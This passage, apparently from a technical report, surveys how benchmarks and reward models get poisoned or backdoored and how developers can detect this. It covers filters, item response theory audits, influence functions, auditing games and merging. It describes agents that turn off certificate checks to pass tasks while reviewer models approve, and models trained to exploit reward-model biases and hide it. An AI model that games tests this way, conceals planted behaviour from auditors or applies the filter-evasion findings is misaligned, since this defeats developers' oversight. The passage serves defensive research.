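A successor can also inherit a bias more directly, by being trained against the same reward model again. The KL penalty measures only how far the policy has moved since the start of the current round, so if a developer starts each round from the result of the previous one, the penalty does not count earlier changes. With a bonus of 0.5 and β at 0.1, the optimal frequency of a behaviour that started at 0.1 percent is 13 percent after one round and 96 percent after two.

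Developers who train different starting models with the same corrupted reward model will see different amounts of the same bias. Suppose three developers use the reward model from this example, and their starting models show the behaviour in 0.1, 0.2 and 1 percent of responses. At the optimum, their trained models show it in about 13, 23 and 60 percent. As in the bank example, comparing the three trained models would make the 13 percent look normal.

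Separate reward models may share a part, such as the ready-made encoders in many image reward models. An image altered to deceive one of these encoders might mislead several reward models built on it, even if different teams trained them. Similarly, the text models Rufus-Air and Olmo 3 both relied on Qwen models to score responses.

A biased model can also become a component shared by other systems and affect their output. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used number sequences to give models a preference for an animal, then had those models interpret prompts for an image generator. The generator drew the preferred animal more often than it did with the original model, although only the model that interpreted the prompts had changed. Preferences for a colour or a style did not carry over. A developer who checked only the image generator's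 training data would have missed the source of the bias.

### Biases that fall on a group of people

Shared faults are especially serious when they affect how models treat people. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) used a dialect as the trigger for toxic responses in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* They paired prompts in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) with toxic responses based on racial stereotypes, then mixed these pairs with ordinary instructions. An automated classifier scored the toxicity of each model's responses to prompts in AAVE and to the same prompts in Standard American English (SAE).

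The poisoning took place during supervised fine-tuning. The study used no preference data or reward model, so it shows what a planted social bias can look like but not whether a corrupted reward would produce one. The table gives toxicity scores for two Llama-3.2 models, with one result for each setting.

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | 1B model, AAVE / SAE | 3B model, AAVE / SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
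| 0 | 4,000 | 0.6 / 0.3 | 5.3 / 0.8 |
| 4 | About 4,000 | 1.0 / 0.0 | 1.8 / 1.7 |
| 40 | About 4,000 | 8.0 / 1.8 | 3.4 / 1.2 |
| 200 | About 4,000 | 23.8 / 11.5 | 35.1 / 4.5 |
| 50 | 15,000 | 1.0 / 0.6 | 16.6 / 0.4 |
| 100 | 15,000 | 4.4 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.5 |
| 200 | 15,000 | 66.1 / 7.4 | 2.4 / 1.8 |

At the highest poisoning rate, about 5 percent, both models became far more toxic towards AAVE prompts than towards SAE ones. The other results are erratic. The 3B model already treated the dialects differently before any poisoning, and four of its six poisoned versions were less toxic towards AAVE than the clean one. Abbas and colleagues conclude that even minimal poisoning has a significant effect and that larger models are more susceptible, but with 200 poisoned examples among 15,000, only the smaller model changed dramatically. Separating the effect of the poison from chance would require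 several runs for each setting.

The researchers also report that, when given hostile prompts that the clean models had refused, the poisoned models produced racial slurs that were not in the poisoned data. This looks like another case of narrow training making a model behave worse more generally.

Duan and colleagues provide the missing evidence that a corrupted reward can produce a social bias, though only in image generators. When asked for an attractive lady, the two clean generators drew a woman with black skin in about 2 percent of images. After reinforcement learning against reward models that favoured black skin, SDXL did so in 52 percent and Stable Diffusion 3.5 in 68 percent. The original 2 percent is itself badly skewed, so a developer who noticed the increase might well have mistaken it for a deliberate correction.

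## Detecting a tampered benchmark

Keeping a bias out of a model is easier than tracing it afterwards, so developers have good reason to examine a benchmark before using it. The checks that take the least effort run automatically on the text. More laborious checks include auditing individual questions, comparing the benchmark with other tests, and reading what models did to get their scores.

### Filters for unusual examples

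Many poison filters give each example a suspicion score and discard the highest-scoring ones. Wu and colleagues tried two such filters on BenchDoor. The first uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. Strange strings, such as the rare words in many older backdoors, have high perplexity. The second uses loss, which here measures how badly a model predicts the reference answer after training on the poisoned data. One might expect a wrong answer to have a high loss.

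Each filter was summarised by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned example gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect filter has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

| Task | Median perplexity, clean | Median perplexity, poisoned | AUROC, high perplexity | AUROC, high loss |
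|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 24.65 | 20.70 | 0.414 | 0.029 |
| TweetEval | 233.11 | 59.01 | 0.098 | 0.000 |
| FalseReject | 92.39 | 34.76 | 0.084 | 0.000 |

Both filters failed. When set to flag at most 5 percent of clean examples, the perplexity filter caught 2.8 percent of the poisoned examples in MMLU and none in the other two tasks.

But a filter with an AUROC near zero separates poisoned from clean examples well and only ranks them in the wrong order, while one with an AUROC near 0.5 barely separates them. On TweetEval, a poisoned post had lower perplexity than a clean one about 90 percent of the time, so a filter that discarded the posts with the lowest perplexity would have an AUROC of 0.902. Reversing the loss filter would give 0.971 on MMLU and almost exactly 1 on the other two tasks. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that filtering in the opposite direction may help but did not test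 it.

A defender could probably have known to look for low loss rather than high loss. The attacker's answers follow a simple rule, such as always choosing the first option, and the model had already learned that rule when the loss was measured. Any backdoor that works reliably should have a low loss by the end of training. Before training, though, the same wrong answers would probably have had a high loss, so the right direction may depend on when the developer measures. Looking for examples whose loss falls unusually far during training might work better than either measurement alone, but this too is untested.

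It is much harder to predict whether tampering will raise or lower perplexity. The attacker's posts about AI had lower perplexity than real social media posts when measured with GPT-2, possibly because they were machine-generated. A rare word would have raised perplexity, and the altered option labels in MMLU barely changed it.

A developer who doesn't know whether poisoned examples have unusually high or low loss can read examples from both ends of the ranking. In the TweetEval training set, 1,000 of the 10,000 examples were poisoned. If the clean examples in the filter test were typical, nearly all of the 1,000 examples with the lowest loss would be poisoned, and someone who read ten of them would find ten posts about AI labelled negative.

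Automatically deleting the examples at one end of the loss ranking would be less sensible, because even a clean dataset has examples with the lowest loss, including easy questions, duplicates and standard refusals. If 1 percent of 10,000 examples are poisoned, a filter that catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of clean ones will discard 90 poisoned examples and 495 clean ones.

### Questions that strong models get wrong

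The next step is to check the reference answers. In the most direct method, experts solve the questions without seeing those answers, and the developer investigates every disagreement. This catches false answers, but it cannot reveal that someone left a subject out of the benchmark. It is also expensive, so developers need a way to decide which questions to check first.

Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for human exams, can provide one. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In the version used by Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, the probability that a model gives the reference answer is

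P = c + (d − c) σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the probability changes with ability. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the Bradley–Terry model. The floor c allows for guessing, and the ceiling d is the probability for an arbitrarily strong model.

For a sound question, d should be close to 1. If the reference answer is wrong, stronger models are less likely to give it. Land and Bikel therefore fit each question twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once at 0, and flag the question if the second version fits the responses better.

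The analysis covered 114 models and about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks. Among the 200 most suspicious questions, 95 percent had a wrong reference answer, excluding those with no single best answer. GPT-5.4 judged whether each reference answer was wrong after reading other models' arguments for and against it, and a human review found that it was sometimes too willing to accept the reference. A much simpler method, counting how many of the ten strongest models missed each question, reached 91.5 percent.

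The method needs a fairly large and varied group of models. Among the 100 most suspicious questions, precision was 98 percent with all 114 models, 85 percent with 15, and 71 percent with seven.

The calculation leaves out some false answers. Land and Bikel first removed 1,685 questions on which all the generative models agreed, because these can't be used to measure differences in ability. The models were right on most of them, but on a few they all contradicted the reference answer. An attacker's false answer could easily be among those few, so a developer should check them separately, as Land and Bikel did.

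The method also raises false alarms on hard questions with a tempting wrong option, because strong models may agree on that option while weak ones guess. It flagged six of 165 expert-written GPQA questions, which the study treats as correct. A high score is therefore a reason to check a question but not to change its answer.

Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, measure how well each question agrees with the rest of the test. If two questions measure the same skill, models that get one right should be more likely to get the other right. For each pair, they fit a rising function that predicts one result from the other and calculate how much of the variation it explains. They make the value negative if the two results move in opposite directions. A question with a low average across its pairs is suspicious.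 The AUROC for finding known bad questions was 0.908 on a high-school mathematics test, 0.873 on GSM8K and 0.861 on part of MMLU. Ordinary correlation did about as well, with 0.889, 0.872 and 0.865.

Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, used similar statistics to guide expert review of nine benchmarks, and up to 84 percent of the flagged questions were faulty. According to a Stanford AI Lab post about this work, it makes sense to combine several methods because each flagged a different set of questions and none found every invalid one.

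### Why consistent poison can pass an audit

All these statistics identify questions that are inconsistent with the rest of the test. They should work well against a few false answers but can fail if the attacker controls a large share of the questions.

Suppose some of a test's 100 questions are poisoned, and Hardy and colleagues' measure gives a score of 0.1 for a pair of clean questions, 0.9 for a poisoned pair, and −0.1 for a mixed pair. Results on the poisoned questions match so closely because a model that has learned the attacker's rule passes them all and other models fail them all.

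| Poisoned questions out of 100 | Average score, honest question | Average score, poisoned question |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 | −0.06 |
| 10 | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| 18 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 30 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

When 18 or more questions are poisoned, the untampered questions look more suspicious than the poisoned ones. A developer who then removed the most suspicious questions would leave the benchmark with a larger share of poisoned ones.

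Every task in Roesner and Kohno's certificate benchmark required the same flaw, turning off the certificate check. An IRT analysis of such a benchmark would measure how readily a model turns off the check, but the result would be labeled programming ability. Searching for groups of questions whose results correlate with each other but not with the rest might expose a poisoned minority, but it would not work here because there are no untampered tasks for comparison.

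BenchDoor shows that checking the answers in a test set can miss tampering. When the poisoned examples appear only in the training data, every answer in the test set is correct, so the developer has to audit the training data too.

The audit can also go wrong if the models taking part have already learned the attacker's answers. Land and Bikel found that the reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78 percent of the reference answers they had flagged as wrong in preference benchmarks, compared with 38 percent for its peers. They suggest that it may have been trained on the benchmark data or tuned too closely to these benchmarks by its developers, but the responses alone aren't enough to tell which. The reward model behind Rufus-Air belongs to the same series, although this result doesn't show that it has the same problem.

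Respected benchmarks contain many honest errors, so a wrong answer does not prove tampering. A pattern across errors is more informative, for example if they all favour one company, but even a pattern can have an innocent cause. In one part of RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, the method flagged 32 percent of the questions, compared with less than 1 percent in GSM8K. RM-Bench pairs a short preferred response with a detailed rejected one, and in some cases the detailed response is better despite a deliberately inserted mistake. A developer should find out how the questions were made before accusing anyone.

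### Comparing scores on different tests

A developer can also test the same model on an independently built benchmark of the same skill. Suppose a model scores 60 on a new benchmark and 55 on an older, independent one. After training on data that came with the new benchmark, it scores 90 and 57. The much larger gain on the new benchmark suggests that the model learned something specific to it.

A model that scores better on a new benchmark than on others may have memorised test questions, learned a shortcut, adapted to an unusual format or acquired a real skill that only the new benchmark measures. Land and Bikel found that reward models tend to do better on preference tests than on factual ones relative to their overall ability, typically by 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations. A gap between tests can therefore come from ordinary specialisation.

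The absence of a gap is even weaker evidence. BenchDoor's poisoned data raised scores even on an unmodified test set, and might well have raised them on a second honest benchmark too, because most of the training examples were useful. Neither score would reveal a backdoor if its trigger was missing from both tests.

Comparisons are better at exposing a cue shared by the training and test sets, such as the instruction wordings that revealed the right option in BenchDoor's MMLU task. A program that read only the instruction could have answered every test question correctly, when guessing would have got about 25 percent right. A developer can run this check in minutes. It would not have worked on FalseReject, where every test prompt began with the same sentence, but scoring the model again without that sentence might have exposed the cue.

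The second test can be small. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that about ten well-chosen questions were enough to estimate the score on several of the benchmarks, at 1 to 3 percent of the usual cost. A test this short is useful for comparing overall scores but would probably miss a rare trigger.

A different kind of comparison uses neutral tasks, which belong to the same field as the benchmark but neither require nor hint at the suspected behaviour. For example, Roesner and Kohno's tasks with ordinary websites exposed the agents that had learned to turn off certificate checks.

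Code with this flaw still passes neutral tasks, so the developer has to inspect the answers as well as the scores. Roesner and Kohno note that standard tools for finding insecure code would easily have caught it. But an attacker could choose a subtler flaw, and a clean result on neutral tasks covers only the behaviours the developer thought to look for.

### Review by other models

A language model can read far more tasks and proposed changes than a person, but it may make the same assumptions that let the tampering succeed. SICA, one of Roesner and Kohno's self-modifying agents, had a committee of three judge models with different instructions. When Qwen3.5-397B proposed turning off certificate checks, all three approved making the change "universal and unconditional". Their objections were about complexity and testing, not security.

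In the run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent in charge of improvements called its own rule a "security anti-pattern" and proposed limiting it. The committee only asked for simpler wording, and the unsafe rule remained.

Roesner and Kohno then added a fourth reviewer to a run with Qwen3.5-397B and told it to veto anything that raised a security problem. In the first generation, the reviewer approved turning off the checks, reasoning that the rule applied only to test environments, where strict checking would make the agent fail. The resulting agent wrote vulnerable code for half of the new tasks. In the next generation, the reviewer blocked the proposal because it traded security for a higher score, and required the agent to try a secure connection first. All the solutions to the new tasks were then safe.

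This single experiment gives no reliable estimate of how often such a reviewer would work, but it shows that the same model with the same job can give opposite verdicts one generation apart. A single approval is therefore weak evidence of safety. In the first verdict, the reviewer also used the benchmark's demands as a reason to accept the flaw. A developer could reduce this pressure by hiding the scores from the reviewer and asking only whether the change would be safe in ordinary use. Roesner and Kohno suggest a veto that the system enforces regardless of the score.

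### Reading transcripts

Transcripts record each step of a model's attempt at a task, so they can show how the model earned a pass. Spot-checking a few transcripts is unlikely to find rare problems.

CAISI combines the scores of several reviewer models, so the result depends less on one reviewer's mistakes. When the reviewers disagree, staff use the case to clarify the rules. Examples of what does and does not count as cheating also helped, and clearer task instructions reduced false alarms.

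CAISI designed this process to catch models that cheat on sound tests, but its guidance doesn't include a figure for the share of cheating it catches. A developer can estimate that share by adding known cases of cheating to the logs. If reviewers find 18 of 20, the estimate is 90 percent, but with only 20 cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 68 to 99 percent. The estimate also applies only to the kinds of cheating the developer added.

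Reviewers looking for a tampered test should compare failed attempts with successful ones. If every successful attempt at a task removes a safeguard, as in Roesner and Kohno's certificate benchmark, the task needs investigation even if the model followed its instructions. Publishing the logs of these attempts lets other people check them too. After someone discovered that models could find answers in SWE-bench's version history, outsiders used published logs to measure the effect on the leaderboard.

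### A plan for one new benchmark

Suppose a hospital software company wants to use a new benchmark of 1,000 multiple-choice questions about medicines, which comes with 10,000 training examples. It first confirms that it has the publisher's original files, then examines them in this order:

1. List the subjects and look for gaps. Check whether a program can predict the answers from the instructions or the layout alone.
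2. Collect answers from at least 30 varied models. Pick the 50 most suspicious questions, add every question on which the models unanimously contradict the reference answer, and draw another 150 at random.
3. Have pharmacists answer all of these without seeing the reference answers. If the 150 random questions contain no errors, the company can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 2 percent of the benchmark's answers are wrong.
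4. Sort any errors by subject, author and the answer they favour. If nine out of 12 favour one manufacturer, check every question that mentions that manufacturer and ask how the publisher wrote them.
5. Train a small disposable model on the 10,000 examples, and another on the same number of examples from a trusted source. Read the 50 training examples with the lowest loss and the 50 with the highest.
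6. Give both models an independent test about medicines and 300 neutral questions about treatment, then read the answers.

Suppose the trusted model recommends the manufacturer's drug in 60 of the 300 answers and the other model does so in 105. The difference of 15 percentage points is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of questions. The company should repeat the training with a different random seed, because one unusual run could also produce a gap. If the gap remains and the drug is not the better treatment, the company should reject the data, even if it never finds out whether someone planted the bias.

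## Detecting a tampered reward model

People can read a benchmark's questions and answers, but a reward model produces only scores. A developer who trained the model can start by examining the preference pairs used to train it, but one who downloaded it often has only the model itself and must test its scores or look inside the network.

### Filters for preference pairs

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, tested whether filters designed for image classifiers could find poisoned preference pairs. They used 42,537 pairs from HH-RLHF and three models with 7 billion parameters each. In each poisoned pair, they added a trigger to the prompt and swapped the labels.

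In the most effective attack, the researchers trained a model on the clean data, ranked the pairs by how strongly it favoured the preferred response, and poisoned those at the top. With Llama 2 7B, poisoning the top 0.5 percent (about 212 pairs) led to responses that GPT-4 rated 3.42 out of 5 for harmfulness on average. When the pairs were chosen at random, the researchers had to poison 4 percent of them to reach about the same rating (3.43).

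The filters did poorly. One filter flagged pairs whose internal representations lay far out along the direction in which the dataset varied most. Poisoned images tend to collect there, but the poisoned pairs did not. Another grouped pairs by how they would change the model's weights, but the only mostly poisoned groups contained one to five pairs. A third removed the pairs with the highest loss but missed most of the poisoned ones.

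Removing the pairs with the lowest loss worked better, as it might have in BenchDoor. On Mistral 7B with 5 percent poison, it removed about 60 percent of the poisoned pairs when they were chosen by ranking, but it did badly when they were chosen in other ways. The poisoned pairs left after the better result would equal 2 percent of the original dataset. In another test on Mistral 7B, poisoning the top 1 percent had about three-quarters of the effect of poisoning the top 4 percent, so the attack would probably still have worked after filtering.

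These experiments used DPO, but a separate reward model learns from the same kind of preference pairs with a similar loss, so it may be just as hard to protect.

Filters based on reward scores did little better against BadReward, the attack on image generators. Duan and colleagues tried two, with AUROCs of 0.657 and 0.670. When allowed to flag 5 percent of clean pairs, neither caught more than 8.6 percent of the poisoned ones. In a dataset of 44,900 pairs, 2 percent of them poisoned, such a filter would flag about 2,300 pairs, of which at most about 77 would be poisoned. That is about 3 percent, only slightly more than the 2 percent a reviewer would expect to find by reading pairs at random.

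### Checking each annotator

A developer can also ask a second annotator to relabel some of the pairs. The results are much more useful when the developer breaks them down by annotator and subject.

Suppose one annotator labelled the 200 pairs about reading someone's private messages from the earlier example, along with 1,800 other pairs, and flipped 120 of the 200. If honest annotators disagree on 20 percent of ordinary pairs and 10 percent of pairs about private messages, a random sample of 100 of this annotator's pairs would contain about 24 disagreements instead of 19, a difference that chance could easily produce. But a sample of 30 pairs about private messages would contain about 17 disagreements instead of three.

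This check relies on the second annotator being independent and on the wrong labels looking wrong, so it would not help against BadReward.

### Influence functions

Influence functions measure a pair by its effect on the reward model instead of by how unusual it looks. The most direct way to find that effect would be to train the reward model again without the pair, but doing so for every pair would be far too expensive. An influence function estimates the result from a single trained model:

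Influence of pair i = −g_val · H⁻¹ · g_i

Here g_i is the gradient of the loss on pair i, which describes how that pair pushes on the model's parameters. H is a matrix that describes how the total training loss curves around the trained model, and its inverse converts g_i into an estimated change in the parameters. g_val is the gradient of the loss on a set of trusted pairs. A positive influence means giving pair i more weight would make the reward model worse on the trusted pairs.

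The private-messages example has only one parameter, the gap between the rewards of the safe and unsafe responses. After 120 random flips the gap is −0.36, which gives the safe response a 41 percent chance of winning. Adding another pair that favours the unsafe response would lower the gap by 0.41 / (200 × 0.41 × 0.59), or about 0.0085. Lowering the gap increases the loss on a trusted set where the safe response wins 95 percent of the time, so all 118 pairs that favour the unsafe response have a positive influence on that loss. The attacker flipped 114 of them.

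The result depends on the trusted set. If the developer drew it from the same poisoned data, the safe response would win 41 percent of those pairs too. The reward model would already fit them as well as it could, so g_val would be zero and every pair would appear to have no influence.

In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried influence functions on a reward model based on Llama-3-8B. They flipped labels in a set of 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF to favour longer responses in one experiment and sycophantic ones in another.

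| | Length | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Labels flipped | 6.56% | 4.17% |
| Trusted pairs | 2,629 | 171 |
| AUROC, influence functions | 0.80 | 0.711 |
| AUROC, outlier filters | About 0.6 | About 0.6 |

The method still worked with 50 trusted pairs, but they had to resemble the training data. With trusted pairs from a different dataset, the AUROC fell to 0.620. Preparing a dataset of 100,000 pairs took about 11 hours, but computing the influences then took only about a minute and a half. A developer could therefore look for several different biases without much extra time.

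Influence functions also found labelling errors that nobody had planted. Min and colleagues applied them to the original HH-RLHF labels, using trusted pairs whose preferred responses were concise. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 pairs ranked most harmful to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random.

In all of these tests, the researchers looked for a bias they already had in mind and chose trusted pairs to match it. They did not test the method against an attacker who selects pairs to evade it. If the trusted pairs include nothing about private messages, the flipped labels may seem to have almost no influence.

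A developer can also try to make training tolerate bad labels. The version of DPO that gave little protection in POISONBENCH was designed for random labeling errors, whereas *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes versions designed to withstand an attacker who can flip a limited number of labels.

### Matched responses

A developer without the preference pairs can still test how particular features affect the reward model's scores. The simplest test is to change one feature of a response and compare the scores of the two versions.

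Suppose the bank from the earlier example suspects its reward model of favouring the high-fee fund. The bank collects 400 responses that recommend some other fund and makes a copy of each, changing only the fund's name to that of the high-fee fund. Swapping the name is better than adding a sentence about the fund, because many reward models favour longer responses.

If the difference in reward has a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the average over 400 pairs is 0.05. The bank could then reliably detect a bonus of 0.25. In the earlier table, a bonus of that size made a rare behaviour only slightly more common, so the test could find a bias before it had much effect on the policy. But if the bias depends on a trigger, the prompts need to contain that trigger.

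The hard part is knowing which features to change. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had a language model propose biases and refine them over several rounds. This method recovered known biases and found new ones. For example, Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often favoured responses with redundant spacing or made-up content. An automated search can try many more ideas than a person can, including some a person might never think of, but it can still miss a bias that appears only in unusual conversations.

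### Comparing reward models

A developer can compare the suspect reward model with one trained on data from a different source, without guessing which feature the tampering targets. Rewards have no fixed zero, so the developer should compare how much each model's reward differs between two responses to the same prompt.

Even untampered reward models often disagree with each other. If two models disagree on 15 percent of 100,000 ordinary pairs, the 200 corrupted pairs about private messages will make up little more than 1 percent of all disagreements. Sorting the disagreements by subject makes the tampering much easier to see, because the models may disagree on nearly every pair about private messages.

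Another approach is to train several reward models as an ensemble and look for responses on which their scores vary widely. This works badly if all the models learned from the same poisoned data. Suppose a developer trains five models, each on a different random sample from one dataset, and each sample includes about 200 pairs on private messages. The standard deviation of the fitted gap is roughly 1/√(np(1 − p)), where n is the number of pairs and p is the share won by the safe response. The table also includes an ensemble in which each model learned from a different supplier's data.

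| Training data for the five models | Average gap | Spread between models |
|---|---|---|
| Samples of one clean dataset | 2.94 | 0.32 |
| Samples of one poisoned dataset | −0.36 | 0.14 |
| Five suppliers, one of them poisoned | 2.28 | About 1.3 |

The five reward models agree more closely after the poisoning than before, so an alarm based on disagreement would be more likely to go off for the clean dataset. A majority vote would not help either, because all five poisoned models would score the unsafe response higher about 97 percent of the time.

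The five-supplier ensemble exposes the problem because one model gives a gap of −0.36 while the other four give about 2.94. The ensemble's average still favours the safe response. But this works only if the suppliers did not all use the same judge model to label their pairs.

### Why a high rank is weak evidence

Developers often choose a reward model by its rank on a benchmark such as RewardBench or its successor, RewardBench 2. These benchmarks test whether the model scores the better response higher than the alternatives.

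Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) show in *SAFER* how much such a score can miss. They trained reward models on about 102,000 pairs, mostly about safety, and flipped some of the labels. They chose which pairs to flip either at random or by which seemed most important for teaching the model to prefer safe responses. The table shows RewardBench scores for a model based on Llama-3.2-1B, with one result for each setting.

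| Labels flipped | Random flips: safety | Random flips: chat | Chosen flips: safety | Chosen flips: chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.30 | 89.39 | 92.30 | 89.39 |
| 0.5% | 93.24 | 91.90 | 83.11 | 89.11 |
| 1% | 91.89 | 89.94 | 79.73 | 89.11 |
| 2.5% | 92.03 | 88.27 | 78.11 | 87.71 |
| 5% | 92.84 | 84.08 | 71.76 | 91.34 |

Flipping 5 percent of the labels in the most damaging way lowered the safety score by more than 20 points but raised the chat score by two. A benchmark that tested only chat would have ranked the poisoned reward model above the clean one.

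RewardBench tests safety, so it would have exposed this attack. It would be much less likely to expose a narrower attack, such as the private-messages attack, which barely changed overall accuracy.

The benchmark's own labels may also be wrong. An attacker who corrupted both the benchmark and the reward model could make the reward model's errors count as correct answers. Ordinary mistakes can have a similar effect, as with the Skywork reward model that agreed with many wrong answers in Land and Bikel's audit.

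### Looking inside the reward model

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to represent another model's internal activity using a few active features out of many thousands. Researchers work out what a feature means by reading the text that activates it most strongly.

Shi and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on the internal activity of their reward models. They looked for features that activated very differently on preferred and rejected responses, had GPT-4o rate how relevant these were to safety, and kept the 32 rated highest. The feature with the greatest contrast between the two kinds of response responded to harmful, explicit or discriminatory content. In a separate check on 500 random features, GPT-4o's ratings exactly matched human ratings more than 80 percent of the time.

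The researchers then used the 32 features to score each preference pair by how much safer the preferred response seemed than the rejected one. They flipped the highest-scoring pairs for the attack and removed the lowest-scoring pairs to clean the data. Removing 4 percent of the original pairs raised the 1B model's safety score from 92.30 to 94.20 and a 3B model's from 94.86 to 96.46.

These gains are modest, and removing pairs at random also moved the score by up to about a point. The main experiments cleaned only the original datasets, which contained ordinary labelling errors. The method might work better on flipped safety labels, because a pair whose preferred response is unsafe should get a very low score. It is less likely to find a bias towards one company, because that bias would not depend on any of the 32 safety features.

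### Auditing games

Finding a suspicious feature is easier when the researcher already knows what is wrong. In an auditing game, one group plants a hidden flaw in a model and another group tries to find it without being told what it is.

In 2025, Anthropic ran an auditing game in which four teams investigated a model that the company had trained to exploit biases in reward models and to hide that it was doing so (*Open source replication of the auditing game model organism*). *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that there were 52 biases to find and that not every team succeeded, even after tens of hours of work.

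Researchers later created an open version of this model from Llama 3.3 70B, first training it on invented documents describing the 52 biases. Anthropic says this version withstands black-box red-teaming, in which auditors try to expose the hidden behaviour without seeing the model's internal activity. An auditor who can only talk to a model may therefore miss a flaw that affects many of its responses.

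In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested different kinds of access on a larger scale. They planted one of 14 hidden behaviours in each of 56 models and trained the models not to admit to it. The behaviours included flattery, self-promotion and secret loyalty to a country. An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

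The agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0 percent with the best additional tool. That tool used another model to write many different opening passages, which the model under investigation continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. Sparse autoencoders helped little, and a technique meant to make the models more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3 percent. Some tools produced useful evidence that the agent ignored or misunderstood, so a person might have done better with them.

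The tools' success also depended on how the researchers planted the behaviour. The best tool reached success rates above 80 percent on models trained on documents describing the behaviour, but it helped much less with models trained on examples of the behaviour in conversation. A policy trained against a corrupt reward also learns from examples of behaviour, so it may be closer to the harder cases. However, none of the tested models learned their behaviour through reinforcement learning.

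Other tests have had mixed results. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an Anthropic agent that held hundreds of conversations in parallel found seven of ten planted behaviours. Kocher and colleagues describe a game in which auditors tried to identify which of five models were deliberately performing badly. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly.

Auditors can look for leads by comparing a fine-tuned model with the version from before fine-tuning. Kocher and colleagues' method runs both models on ordinary web text and records which tokens the fine-tuned model rates more highly than the original does. For example, a model trained on false claims about baking may give more weight to the word "cake" even in unrelated text. On models with planted biases, one pass found words related to about a third of the biases.

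In all these games, auditors examined models that write text. A reward model is easier to test in one respect, because it scores any response and can't refuse to answer or give a misleading explanation. But it also produces no text to read, so an auditor has to find the bias from the pattern of scores. This makes the choice of test responses even more important.

### Repair by averaging

A developer who suspects a backdoor may try to remove it without finding the trigger. In model merging, the developer averages the weights of two models that started from the same base model:

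θ_merged = 0.5 θ_A + 0.5 θ_B

Merging a backdoored model with one that lacks the backdoor, by averaging their weights, halves the weight changes that created the backdoor, which may be enough to stop it working. Tong and colleagues tested this on the Mistral judge from BadJudge, using the attack where the attacker controlled the weights and chose a rare word as the trigger.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Average score of the attacker's model |
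|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% | 4.90 |
| Examples of good judging in the prompt | 75.0% | 4.65 |
| Further training on clean data | 6.25% | 2.79 |
| Merging with another judge | 0% | 1.62 |

The merged judge also agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 53.8 percent of ordinary responses, compared with 45.0 percent for the poisoned judge.

Both of the merged judges were poisoned. One had learned to rate single responses and the other to choose between two, so their backdoors may have changed the weights in different ways, allowing averaging to weaken those changes. Averaging is unlikely to weaken a backdoor if both models learned the same task from the same poisoned data, and it has no effect if their weights are identical.

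Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026) note in *BackFlush* that merging methods generally rely on compatible models verified as clean, and do not guarantee that the whole backdoor will be removed. Tong and colleagues show that a clean partner is not always necessary, but a developer cannot know in advance whether two suspect models will cancel each other's faults. If both came from the same publisher, they could easily share a backdoor.

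*BackFlush* proposes training a suspect model on extra data and then making it unlearn that data, which also appears to remove existing backdoors. It reports attack success rates of about 1 percent after the repair. The repair does not require knowing the trigger, but the test for whether a model needs repair compares it with a clean one. The experiments covered language models fine-tuned on poisoned data, so it is unclear whether the method would work on reward models.

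Averaging the scores of two reward models may be enough to reduce the harm from a general bias that has no trigger. If one model adds a bonus of 0.5 for a certain behaviour and the other adds none, their average adds 0.25. In the earlier example, that would cut the behaviour from 13 percent of responses to 1.2 percent. The second model must not share that bias, but it can have others.

### Innocent biases

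A developer who finds a bias still has to work out where it came from. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy cite earlier work in which reward models favoured length, formatting, made-up content and sycophancy. Many of these preferences probably come from the people who label the data. Annotators may assume that a longer answer is more helpful, or prefer one that agrees with them.

A reward model can also inherit values from pretraining. Developers usually build reward models from language models already trained on a large amount of text, and training on preference pairs corrects only some of what those models learned. If no pair covers a political question, the scores on that question may depend mostly on the original model.

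An unusual bias is better evidence of tampering than a common one, but it may still have an innocent cause. Suppose 1 percent of reward models have been tampered with, and half of those favour one company's products. Suppose also that 1 percent of the untampered models favour that company's products by accident. Out of 10,000 reward models, 50 would have the bias because of tampering and 99 by accident, so only about one in three biased models would have been tampered with.

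Tracing the bias to its source can provide stronger evidence of tampering. If the bias disappears when the developer retrains the reward model without one supplier's preference pairs, and most of the suspicious labels came from one account, an accident becomes less likely. A developer who has only the finished reward model can't make this comparison.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

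*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses assumptions from cryptography to prove that even better testing cannot detect some backdoors.

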